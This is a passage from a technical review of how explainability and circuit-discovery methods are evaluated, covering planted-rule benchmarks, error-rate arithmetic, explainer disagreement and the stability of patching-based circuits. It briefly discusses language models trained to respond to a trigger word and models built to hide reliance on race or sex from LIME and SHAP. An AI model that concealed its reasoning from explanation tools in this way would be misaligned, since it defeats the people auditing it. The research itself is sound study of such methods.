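| InterpBench | The circuit | No |
| Bastings and colleagues | The words that determine the label | No |
| Delaunay | The rule in the instructions | No |
| *Benchmarking Attribution Methods* | An object that cannot help | Yes, but the rule never switches |
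| Hide&Seek | The rule behind the data | No |

The exception in XAI-Units is a network with abrupt changes of slope. The largest change in the explanation after a small edit was 1.9 for integrated gradients and 0.8 for sampled Shapley values, but Lee and colleagues had no correct scores to compare these changes with.

No published study seems to have scored attribution methods on matched sets of edits, where one set switches the model's rule and the other does not. The nearest equivalent for circuits is a group of transformers trained to respond to a cue, which serve as a positive control.

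A simple function shows how the design would work:

$$f(s,a,b)=(1-s)\,a+s\,b$$

The output is a when the switch s is 0, and b when s is 1. When a and b both equal 1, changing s from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 1 but makes it depend on b instead of a. The table gives the scores for s, a and b, with a baseline of zero.

| Explainer | Switch at 0 | Switch at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
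| Leave-one-out | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values capture only half of the reversal. Both compare the input with a baseline where the switch is at 0, so *a* still receives credit. A baseline that kept the switch at 1 would give (0, 0, 1). Experimenters therefore have to decide in advance what counts as a correct attribution.

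To allow an edit that does not switch the rule, the function could have a fourth input that it ignores. Changing this input from 0 to 1 is an edit of the same size and also leaves the output at 1. All four explainers would correctly show no change. The edits that switch the rule must match those that do not, both in size and in their effect on the output. Otherwise, an explainer that reacts more to larger edits could appear to detect the switch. A change in an explanation should also count only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

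### From error rates to a probability

Suppose that an experimenter tests an explainer on 100 edits that switch the rule and 100 that do not. The explanation changes on 85 of the first group and 40 of the second. The explainer seems reasonably good, but the meaning of a changed explanation also depends on how often edits switch the rule in practice. If only 10% of ordinary edits do, then

$$P(\text{switch}\mid\text{changed})=\frac{0.85\times 0.10}{0.85\times 0.10+0.40\times 0.90}=\frac{0.085}{0.445}\approx 0.19$$

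Out of 1,000 ordinary edits, 100 switch the rule, and the explanation changes in 85 of those. The explanation also changes in 360 of the other 900, where the rule stays the same. About four out of five changed explanations are therefore false alarms. An unchanged explanation is more reassuring, since the rule switched in only 15 of those 555 cases, or 2.7%.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the remaining switches. Perfect detection would raise the probability that a changed explanation indicates a genuine change only from 0.19 to 0.22. With the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to about 9% for that probability to reach 0.5.

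The result depends even more on the share of edits that switch the rule. If it were 50% instead of 10%, the probability would be 0.68. This share is unknown for ordinary models, but in principle an experimenter could estimate it from how often explanations change. If they change on a share q of ordinary edits, then the share of edits that switch the rule is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With q at 44.5%, this gives 10%. But a false-alarm rate measured on only 100 edits could easily be off by 10 percentage points. If the true rate were 30%, the same q would imply that 26% of edits switch the rule. If it were 44.5%, the answer would be zero. The test would need many more edits, as well as error rates that apply to the ordinary model.

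### Does the trained model use the planted rule?

A model can learn to give the right answers without using the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An explainer that correctly ignored the central objects would have received a lower score for doing so. This risk remains in some benchmarks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places shapes on complex backgrounds and assumes that the trained network relies on the shapes, because the background does not predict the label.

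Training a network to contain a particular circuit can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied InterpBench's procedure to 30 more programs. It excluded 21 of the resulting transformers because they did not reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs.

Bastings and colleagues tested the trained models on texts that all contained the word or words of a planted rule and were labeled by that rule. Every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the other words gave no clue to the label. These results are good evidence that the models learned the one-word rule. They are weaker evidence for the two-word rules, because every test text contained both words, and a model that ignored the context word could still have scored 100%. If some models did ignore it, that could explain some of the low precision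 scores, although LIME found both words fairly often in the LSTM.

A further test would include texts that contain the indicator word but not its context word, where the label should follow the review's sentiment. Adding the context word would then make the label depend on the indicator instead. If the review's sentiment matched the indicator, the label would stay the same even though the rule had changed. This would provide the missing switch test in an ordinary text classifier.

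Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure what the trained model uses instead of assuming it. They create artificial pictures, tables and time series from which they can cleanly remove a component, and record how much the output changes. The correct score for a component is this change:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

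This solves the problem of a model that ignores the planted features, but the formula applies leave-one-out to whole components, so it still misses redundant ones. An explainer that credited two redundant components would score lower, even though the model might use both.

### Do the error rates carry over?

Compiled transformers may be too clean to represent trained ones. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same job as the originals. *ShapBPT* (2026) tests image explainers on a simpler model, a linear function that outputs the share of an object's pixels that are visible. This function is less realistic than a neural network, but it is useful because the correct scores are certain.

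InterpBench's models are more like ordinary networks than compiled models are. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained transformers, and ACDC's results on them are also closer to its results on normal transformers. However, setting values outside the planted circuits to zero affected the output. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but they also note that many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable.

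InterpBench also describes its models as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small models will not work on large ones. The paper's results cast some doubt on this. The models had very small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, which could explain why some gradient methods failed. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

The results of Bastings and colleagues show how much error rates can vary between two models trained on the same texts. Lee and colleagues found an even larger difference between two versions of one language model. They trained both to give a fixed response to a trigger word, but trained one to do so more reliably. On a scale where 1 means all of the attribution fell on the trigger, leave-one-out scored 1.00 on the more reliable version and 0.08 on the other. Sampled Shapley values scored 0.67 and 0.06. The five explainers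 ranked in the same order on both versions, so a ranking may carry over when the error rates do not. But *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best across all its test conditions, so rankings are not always stable.

Lee and colleagues answer the criticism that hand-built models are artificial by arguing that only these models guarantee a known correct answer, and they include trained versions for comparison. Zhang and colleagues make a more limited claim for AttributionLab, which is that if an explainer is supposed to work on every network of a certain kind, one failure shows that it doesn't, but a pass does not prove that it does. A 40% false-alarm rate on a planted model would therefore be a good reason to distrust a general claim of reliability, but not enough to calculate the probability of a genuine change in another model. For that calculation, the planted model should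 at least have the same architecture as the other model and be tested on the same kind of text and edit. A copy of the other model with a switch trained into it would come closest, although the extra training could change the error rates.

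## Comparing several independent explainers

In the last example, only 19% of the explainer's changed explanations reflected a real change in the model. A second explainer with different weaknesses can add evidence. If both explanations change after the same edit, a change in the model would account for both results, while explainer failure would require two separate errors.

The reasoning goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 considered how to trust mathematical models of populations when every model simplifies. If models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any of the simplifications. Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of AI models.

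### Consistency and agreement

Schuster and Boge propose two criteria. A single method should be consistent, giving similar explanations for similar cases. Different methods should also agree, giving the same explanation for the same case:

$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)<\delta \qquad\text{(consistency)}$$

$$d\big(X(z_i),\phi(\hat X(z_i))\big)<\varepsilon' \qquad\text{(agreement)}$$

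Here z is an input together with its output, X and X̂ are the explanations from two methods, and d and d′ measure distance. The function φ converts one method's explanations into the other's format. Both criteria also require different explanations for clearly different cases, so a method that gives every case the same scores would fail. The methods must also explain the same thing, since an explanation of one prediction need not match an explanation of the whole model.

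Schuster and Boge argue that neither consistency nor agreement between methods is enough alone. Several methods can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement counts only once each has proved consistent. Methods can also be consistent individually but contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. Even meeting both criteria does not guarantee a correct explanation, and Schuster and Boge leave future experiments to test how closely the criteria track correctness.

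The consistency criterion has a serious problem for input edits because it relies on the Prediction Assumption. The gradient of max(a, b) would fail the test for correctly reversing when the larger input changes. Anyone who applied the criterion strictly would discard the explainers that respond to real changes before comparing them. A safer version would test consistency only on edits known to leave the computation unchanged, such as the constant shift or the edits to a planted model that do not switch its rule.

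### How much a second explainer adds

Suppose that a second explainer has the same detection rate of 0.85 and false-alarm rate of 0.40 as the first, and that their errors are independent. This means that among edits that switch the rule, and among those that do not, an error by one explainer makes an error by the other no more likely. If 10% of edits switch the rule, as before, and both explanations change, then

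$$P(\text{switch}\mid\text{both changed})=\frac{0.85^2\times 0.10}{0.85^2\times 0.10+0.40^2\times 0.90}\approx 0.33$$

The table gives the expected results for 1,000 edits.

| Explanations that changed | Edits that switch the rule | Edits that do not | Probability of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 144 | 33% |
| Only one | 26 | 432 | 6% |
| Neither | 2 | 324 | 0.7% |

If only one of the two explanations changes, a real change in the model's reasoning is less likely than it was before anyone ran an explainer. Even when both change, false alarms outnumber real changes two to one. If the explanation from a third independent explainer also changed, the probability of a real change would rise to 0.52.

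If the two explainers share all their errors, the second changes exactly when the first does, and the probability stays at 0.19. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors removes most of the gain, leaving the probability at 0.24. Experimenters could measure this dependence on a planted model by counting how often both explanations change when the rule does not. With these error rates, both would change in 16% of those cases if the errors were independent and in 40% if the explainers shared them all.

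It also matters whether the two explanations change in the same way. Suppose a false alarm moves the top score to one of ten other words at random, while a correct detection always moves it to the word the model now relies on. If two independent explainers both moved their top score to "film", the probability of a genuine change would be 0.83. But explainers that share a weakness may pick the same wrong word.

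Researchers have studied this problem more closely in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This was more common among models that were individually accurate and among those that shared a developer or base architecture. A similar count on planted models would show whether two explainers pick the same wrong words more often than chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies language models used as judges and distinguishes errors that all the judges share from errors that only some share. Explainers could show either pattern. For instance, a model's odd behaviour on unnatural inputs might mislead all the explainers that alter the text, but none that use only gradients at the original input.

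### Which explainers are independent

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about explanations of individual predictions. Among the 25, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on tabular, text and image data, using enough samples for LIME and KernelSHAP that results should have varied little between runs.

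The explainers that agreed tended to share parts of their method. On data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with the averaged gradients of SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, which involve a similar multiplication. Explainers from different pairs disagreed strongly. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same segments, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. On news articles, most pairs of explainers put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

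These figures compare scores for a single input. Two explainers can disagree about every score and still both change when the model does. To detect real changes, researchers would need to compare how much each explanation changed after an edit, relative to how much it varies between identical runs. Krishna and colleagues did not test this.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show how closely some explainers are related. LIME, gradients and SHAP can all come from a single formula:

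$$I(x)=\arg\min_I \sum_{n\in\mathcal N_x} F\big(m(n),\; m(x)+I\cdot(n-x)\big)$$

The formula takes altered inputs n around the original x and finds the scores I with which a linear model best matches the real model m, using F to measure the mismatch. With squared error and random Gaussian noise, this gives a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the scores approach the gradient. The formula gives SHAP when the altered inputs combine features of x with average values, using suitable weights. Both LIME and SHAP can therefore go wrong when the model behaves oddly on altered inputs.

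Some agreement between explainers follows from their definitions alone. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) combined integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. All three give a score of zero to any input with a value of zero. Vascotto and colleagues also rescaled each numerical feature so that its average was zero, so all three would give a person of exactly average age a score of zero for age, however much the model relied on age.

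Explainers can also agree because the model was trained to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models this way and treats the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. Agreement on such a model is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct.

### Combining explanations

A common response to disagreement between explainers is to merge their explanations. *MESD* (2026) takes a weighted average of explainers such as SHAP and LIME to reduce inconsistency. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, warns against this because an average of rankings that differ sharply is "not the consensus of anything". In that study, LIME's most important feature was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

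Averaging the explainers' scores can also hide a change. Suppose one explainer's scores for two words go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while another's go from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, even though both explanations reversed.

Vascotto and colleagues average rankings instead of scores and penalise features whose scores differ in sign between methods. They tested their ensemble on eight tabular datasets. For each case, they generated at least 100 realistic variations, kept those with the same predicted class, and measured the average rank correlation between the explanations. They say an ensemble can be no more stable than its most stable member. It is useful because it flags cases where the methods conflict.

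The results depended heavily on how the explanations were combined. With the same threshold for stability, the ranking method classified 7.5% of white wines as robust, while a simple average of the scores classified 56.5% as robust. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the ranking method gave the higher figure, 65.2% compared with 44.6% for the average. A researcher who wants to know whether a model changed should therefore look at each explainer's results separately before combining them.

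Vascotto and colleagues also trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset. On one set of loan data, the networks disagreed about the predicted class in 43.6% of the cases with unstable explanations and 17.8% of those with stable ones. This suggests that the explainers are not the only source of instability, and that some of it occurs in cases where several answers are plausible given the data. On two other datasets, the networks disagreed about equally often in both groups.

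Some ensembles average over models instead of explainers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) averages SHAP scores over independently trained models, so that features carrying the same information tie instead of being ranked arbitrarily. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that the averaged scores explain a consensus of several models instead of a single model. If one model switches between features that carry the same information after an edit, a consensus over many models could miss the change.

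The same distinction applies to work on Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that predict about equally well but may compute their answers differently. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026), several models learned a simple credit-score formula with low error. The formula gives the number of credit inquiries an average importance of 37.5 and the length of credit history 31.25. SHAP gave 35.8 and 29.6 for a random forest, and 41.8 and 31.4 for a recurrent neural network. These differences may reflect real differences between the models. Li proposes building a set of equally good explanations and combining them, but defines faithfulness as matching the true relationships in the data, so an explanation could be faithful in this sense and still misdescribe the model.

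*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) scores each case by how well the explanations of several equally good models agree, and describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees. A high score suggests that the explanation would stay much the same for another equally good model, but the explainer could still be making the same error on all of them.

### Errors and different questions

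Explainers can also disagree because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, a distribution of altered inputs and a value function (the rule for the output when some features are absent). Plain gradients and KernelSHAP do not meet these conditions, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

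The more two explainers have in common, the more comparable their scores are, but they are also less independent and may share more errors. A partial solution is to use explainers that estimate the same values in different ways, such as Kernel Shapley and Sample Shapley. If both estimates change by more than their re-run noise, sampling error is an unlikely cause. But both methods query the classifier on the same kinds of sentence fragments, so its behaviour on those fragments could still be responsible.

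Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, show how much this choice of altered inputs matters. They used a network that marks flooded areas in radar images. To score a patch of the image, they replaced it and measured how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area marked as flooded. They compared five replacements:

- the darkest value in the image
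- the average value of the background
- a constant drawn at random to match the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order

The maps disagreed about whether water was evidence for or against a flood, although the network was the same. In scenes with narrow rivers, replacing water with average background mostly raised the predicted probability of water elsewhere, so the water counted as evidence against a flood. Shuffling the pixels lowered that probability, which made the same water count as evidence for a flood. Each map correctly records how the network responded to one replacement, and the two conflict only if someone reads both as general accounts of what the network relied on.

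Three of the replacements (average background, the random constant and the patch from another image) gave similar maps. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to the dataset, which is mostly background, so the random replacements also resemble background on average. Because the three methods are nearly the same test, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Interpreting mixed results

When one explanation changes after an edit and the other does not, the 6% in the table applies only if the explainers measure the same thing and have equal, independent error rates. If they measure different things, both explanations may be correct, as with the gradient and the Shapley values of max(a, b). If one explainer is much more sensitive than the other, it may have detected a real change that the other missed.

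Both explanations may also change but disagree, with one explainer's top score moving from "tedious" to "film" and the other's from "tedious" to "sometimes". If the explainers measure the same thing, at least one of the new top words is wrong. One explainer may have correctly detected a real change, or both may be wrong. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of a real change than if both had moved to the same word.

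The hardest case to notice is a genuine change that leaves both explanations the same. The following function has a switch s and four other inputs:

$$f=(1-s)\min(1,\,a+b)+s\,\min(1,\,c+d)$$

Suppose a model outputs a + b when s is 0 and c + d when s is 1, capped at 1 in both cases, and let a, b, c and d all equal 1. When s changes from 0 to 1, the output stays at 1 but now depends on c and d instead of a and b. The gradient is zero for every input before and after the change, because both sums are well above the cap. Leave-one-out also gives only zeros, because either member of each pair is enough to keep the output at 1. Both methods therefore miss the change because the inputs are redundant. Shapley values with a baseline of zero do register it, but they move only a third of the credit from a and b to c and d. Researchers should check that two explainers don't miss the same kinds of change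 before treating their unchanged explanations as evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged.

### Can another score settle the disagreement?

When explainers disagree, researchers often use a perturbation score. They remove the words an explainer ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence falls, assuming that a faithful ranking should produce a large fall. Ju and colleagues call this their second logic trap. When such a test removes a single word, it is leave-one-out, which is itself an attribution method. The test therefore compares one attribution method with another rather than with the truth.

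Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with three explainers on a film-review classifier. Besides leave-one-out, they used Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by padding out the rest of the sentence with blanks. They scored all three with tests that deleted important words, replaced them, or padded unimportant ones, with higher scores being better.

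| Explainer | Deletion test | Replacement test | Padding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each explainer did best on the test that most resembled its own method. Rawal and colleagues' formula shows why this happens more generally. When a score measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to certain altered inputs, the best possible explainer is the one that minimises prediction error on those inputs.

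Schlegel and Hänsch had a similar problem. When they deleted regions by adding noise, the network classified those regions as water whatever they had originally shown, so they had to design another deletion scheme. Even then, they suspect that pixel shuffling scored well in some scenes for the wrong reason. Shuffling small patches of water breaks up their edges, which may make the water look important when the network was mainly reacting to the broken edges.

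Perturbation scores are still useful despite this objection. A deletion test, for example, correctly measures what happens when a word is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that criteria for faithfulness disagree because they define different quantities, not because some of them calculate the same quantity badly. A perturbation score can therefore settle a disagreement only after the researcher has chosen a question. It can also fail at more basic tasks. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested five established quality measures on deliberately degraded explanations. Two ranked them reliably, one scored a scrambled explanation above the intact one, and two systematically gave degraded explanations better scores.

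Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a measure that needs neither correct scores nor altered inputs. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the cases in the dataset most similar on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for those cases match its prediction for the original. If a model uses only income, people with similar incomes should get the same prediction, while people with similar shoe sizes may not.

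Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, a method for scoring explanations, on ten models that based their decisions on race or sex but were built, like those of Slack and colleagues, to hide this from LIME or SHAP. In all ten cases, AXE scored explanations that named the real cause above those that named a decoy. A perturbation score based on the most important feature failed in three cases, and one based on unimportant features failed in seven. Rawal and colleagues attribute these failures to the similarity between the perturbation scores and the explainers, since a model built to fool LIME and SHAP can fool the scores as well.

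AXE can give a high score to an explanation that names features the model does not use, because those features can still predict the model's output. If a dataset gives height in both centimetres and inches and the model uses only centimetres, an explanation that names inches would score just as well. The scores can also be coarse. For one diabetes prediction, with five neighbours, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4, so first and second place differed by only one neighbour.

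Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a good measure should favour different explanations for models that make similar predictions through different mechanisms. AXE cannot do this if the models' predictions on the dataset are identical, because it uses no other information about the model. This also limits its use when an input is slightly edited. The original and edited cases usually have almost the same neighbours, so AXE would give any particular explanation nearly the same score for both, whether or not the model's reasoning had changed.

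## Measuring variation inside the network: exact and approximate causal effects

Most of the explainers compared so far treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs. Researchers can also intervene on the network and measure how much each internal connection contributes to an answer. An exact measurement has no estimation error, so any difference in the result between two inputs comes from the model. But exact measurements are slow, and the approximations that most researchers use can fail like any other explainer.

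### Activation patching

In the earlier verb-agreement example, the measure is how strongly the model favours singular verbs. Researchers call "The book on the table" the clean input and "The books on the table" the corrupted input. To find the causal effect of one connection, an experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on the clean input and record the measure.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the value that passes along the connection.
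3. Run it on the clean input again, but replace the connection's value with the recorded one and let all later layers respond.
4. Subtract the first measure from the new one.

As a formula, this is

$$S(e,x,x')=Y\big(x,\,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,\,M_e(x)\big)$$

where x is the clean input, x′ is the corrupted input, M_e is the value on connection e, and Y is the measure. If the measure falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the effect is −0.15. Many circuit-discovery methods work in the opposite direction, restoring clean values in a corrupted run.

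The result is exact for this pair of inputs, and repeating the measurement gives the same number if the model runs without randomness. But the result depends on the choice of corrupted input. Patching one connection at a time also shares a weakness with leave-one-out. If two connections carry the same information, replacing only one of them may change nothing.

### From fast approximations to a circuit

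GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its components. At two runs per connection and input, exact scores for 1,000 inputs would take about 65 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per input to score every connection. It multiplies the change in a connection's value by the slope of the measure:

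$$\hat S(e,x,x')=\big(M_e(x')-M_e(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M_e}\bigg|_{x}$$

This is accurate if the measure responds linearly to the connection. Otherwise, EAP has the same weakness as the plain gradient. If the measure has levelled off at the clean input, the slope is zero and EAP gives the connection a score of zero, even when patching it would lower the measure. EAP-IG can still detect the effect because it averages the slope at several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does.

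Researchers usually turn scores into a circuit by averaging each connection's score over a dataset, ranking the connections by the size of that average, and keeping those at the top. They may also search for the smallest set of connections that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes.

Averaging and selection can both distort the result. If a connection raises the measure on half the inputs and lowers it on the other half, its average effect may be zero even though it affects the measure on every input. If a circuit keeps only the 200 highest-scoring connections, a tiny change in scores can replace the 200th with the 201st when the two are nearly equal.

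### How much the effects vary between inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact and EAP scores for the connections in GPT-2 small on two tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". In the greater-than task, it has to give an event an end year later than its start year. Méloux and colleagues measured how much each connection's score varied across inputs with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean:

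$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

The ratio of the variation in a connection's score to its average score was often close to 0.5 for the exact scores and often above 1 for EAP.

The variation in the exact scores is real, since those scores involve no approximation. The extra relative variation comes from EAP. But EAP does not simply add random noise to the correct scores, because its standard deviations were generally smaller than the exact ones. Its coefficients were larger because its means had shrunk even more. If E is the error in an EAP score, then

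$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S)=\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(E)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,E)$$

The left side can be smaller than Var(S) only if the covariance is negative, so the error must partly cancel the true effect. This happens when the slope at the clean input is zero and EAP misses the effect altogether. Averaging over more inputs would not remove this kind of error.

A connection's true effect can vary across inputs without any change in the model's mechanism. Suppose a connection always adds twice its value to the output, and patching changes that value by 0.5 on half the inputs and by 1.5 on the other half. The effects are 1 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient of variation is 0.5 although the rule never changes. Now suppose another connection has an effect of 2 on 80% of inputs and no effect on the rest, where the model uses a different route. The mean is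 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the coefficient is again 0.5.

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to look at the scores for individual inputs. If the scores of the important connections rise and fall together, the model may be using one mechanism at different strengths. If some connections stop mattering while others become important, the model is more likely to be switching between mechanisms.

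### How much the circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues then tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit when the data change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta, and added verb agreement as a third task. They changed the data in three ways: bootstrap resampling (drawing examples from the original dataset with replacement), new datasets from the same general source, and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index.

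They did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, so the published averages cover different combinations of model and task. The last column gives averages recalculated from the five combinations they tested in all three ways.

| Change to the data | Published average overlap | Average for the same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
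| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their connections, and 0.799 means about 89%.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual connections are to sampling, but the numbers support this only weakly. Bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset, so the first two rows should be similar, but they are far apart. The quality of the circuits also differed. For the basic Llama model on indirect object identification, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs under bootstrap resampling but only 15% with new datasets. Something besides the choice of examples, perhaps the size of the datasets, probably differed between the tests. Estimating how much of the remaining variation under paraphrasing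 comes from the wording therefore requires a resampling test on matching data.

The circuit also depended on the settings. On the greater-than task, Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits matched the model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% or 20% of inputs. Yet one of those six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the study's reference circuit. The two had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. On indirect object identification the lowest overlap was 0.071, but the two circuits compared had only six and nine connections and shared one. They also disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of inputs, so the difference between them matters less.

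The circuit also depends on how the input is corrupted. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the word embeddings of GPT-2 small, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. They point out that changing the strength also changes the question being tested, because different components may respond to small and large disturbances.

Some connections recur even when many settings are varied at once. Across 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, only 464 of the 32,491 connections ever appeared, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure treats all connections as equally important and could hide a stable core. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two random samples of examples had overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the vectors built from them to steer the model's behaviour were very similar,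 with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The method averages over many features, so swapping a few connections has little effect on the vector.

Méloux and colleagues also note that they computed exact effects for only one small model and two tasks, and tested circuit discovery only with EAP and its variants. They expect other methods to have similar problems because those methods also average scores and select connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

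### Resampling: a fault of the explainer

Wu and colleagues divide the variation into three kinds and attribute each to a different cause. Resampling variation appears when researchers draw new examples from the same source. The model and the population of inputs stay the same, so a circuit meant to describe the whole population should also stay the same. Any difference is an explainer error, even if part of it comes only from having too few examples.

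Wu and colleagues reduce this error with a method called CEAP. It replaces the integrated gradients in EAP-IG with conductance, which weights each slope by how far the connection's value moved while that slope applied. With K steps between the corrupted and clean inputs, the two scores are

$$I_{\mathrm{IG}}=\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k,\qquad I_{\mathrm{Cond}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

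where a_k is the connection's value at step k and g_k is the slope of the measure with respect to that value. Integrated gradients give every slope the same weight, as if the value moved at a constant speed.

Wu and colleagues construct an example where this matters. An input moves from 0 to 3, and the output is the sum of two branches. The table shows the first branch.

| Input | Change in the branch's value | Slope of the output | Change in the output |
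|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first branch contributes 2/3 to the output, which is its conductance. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in the branch's value, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, which gives about 1.11. The second branch contributes exactly 1 by either method. Integrated gradients therefore rank the first branch higher, while conductance and activation patching rank the second higher.

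Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches in the same order as patching when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks combine their components in more complicated ways, so the proof does not extend to whole circuits. In tests on four models, with four samples of 1,000 examples for each task, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. They also reproduced the models' behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's, so the overlap does not seem to come from choosing the same connections regardless of the task. At least part of EAP-IG's instability is therefore explainer failure.

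### Rephrasing: different circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues studied the effect of wording by using CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences from several templates for the same task. For GPT-2 small on verb agreement, the templates formed two clear groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates.

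Noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. But many of these templates are not paraphrases of one another. In "The books that the shop", the verb has to agree with the last noun, which comes right before it. In "The book from the shops", the verb has to agree with the first noun, so the model has to carry information forward from an earlier word, which probably requires different connections. This difference may account for the two groups.

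*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. It traces which earlier components cause each attention head (a component that moves information between words) to attend where it does, without using patching or corrupted inputs. The researchers traced a separate circuit for each of many indirect object identification prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups according to which of the two names came first, and 15 variations in wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

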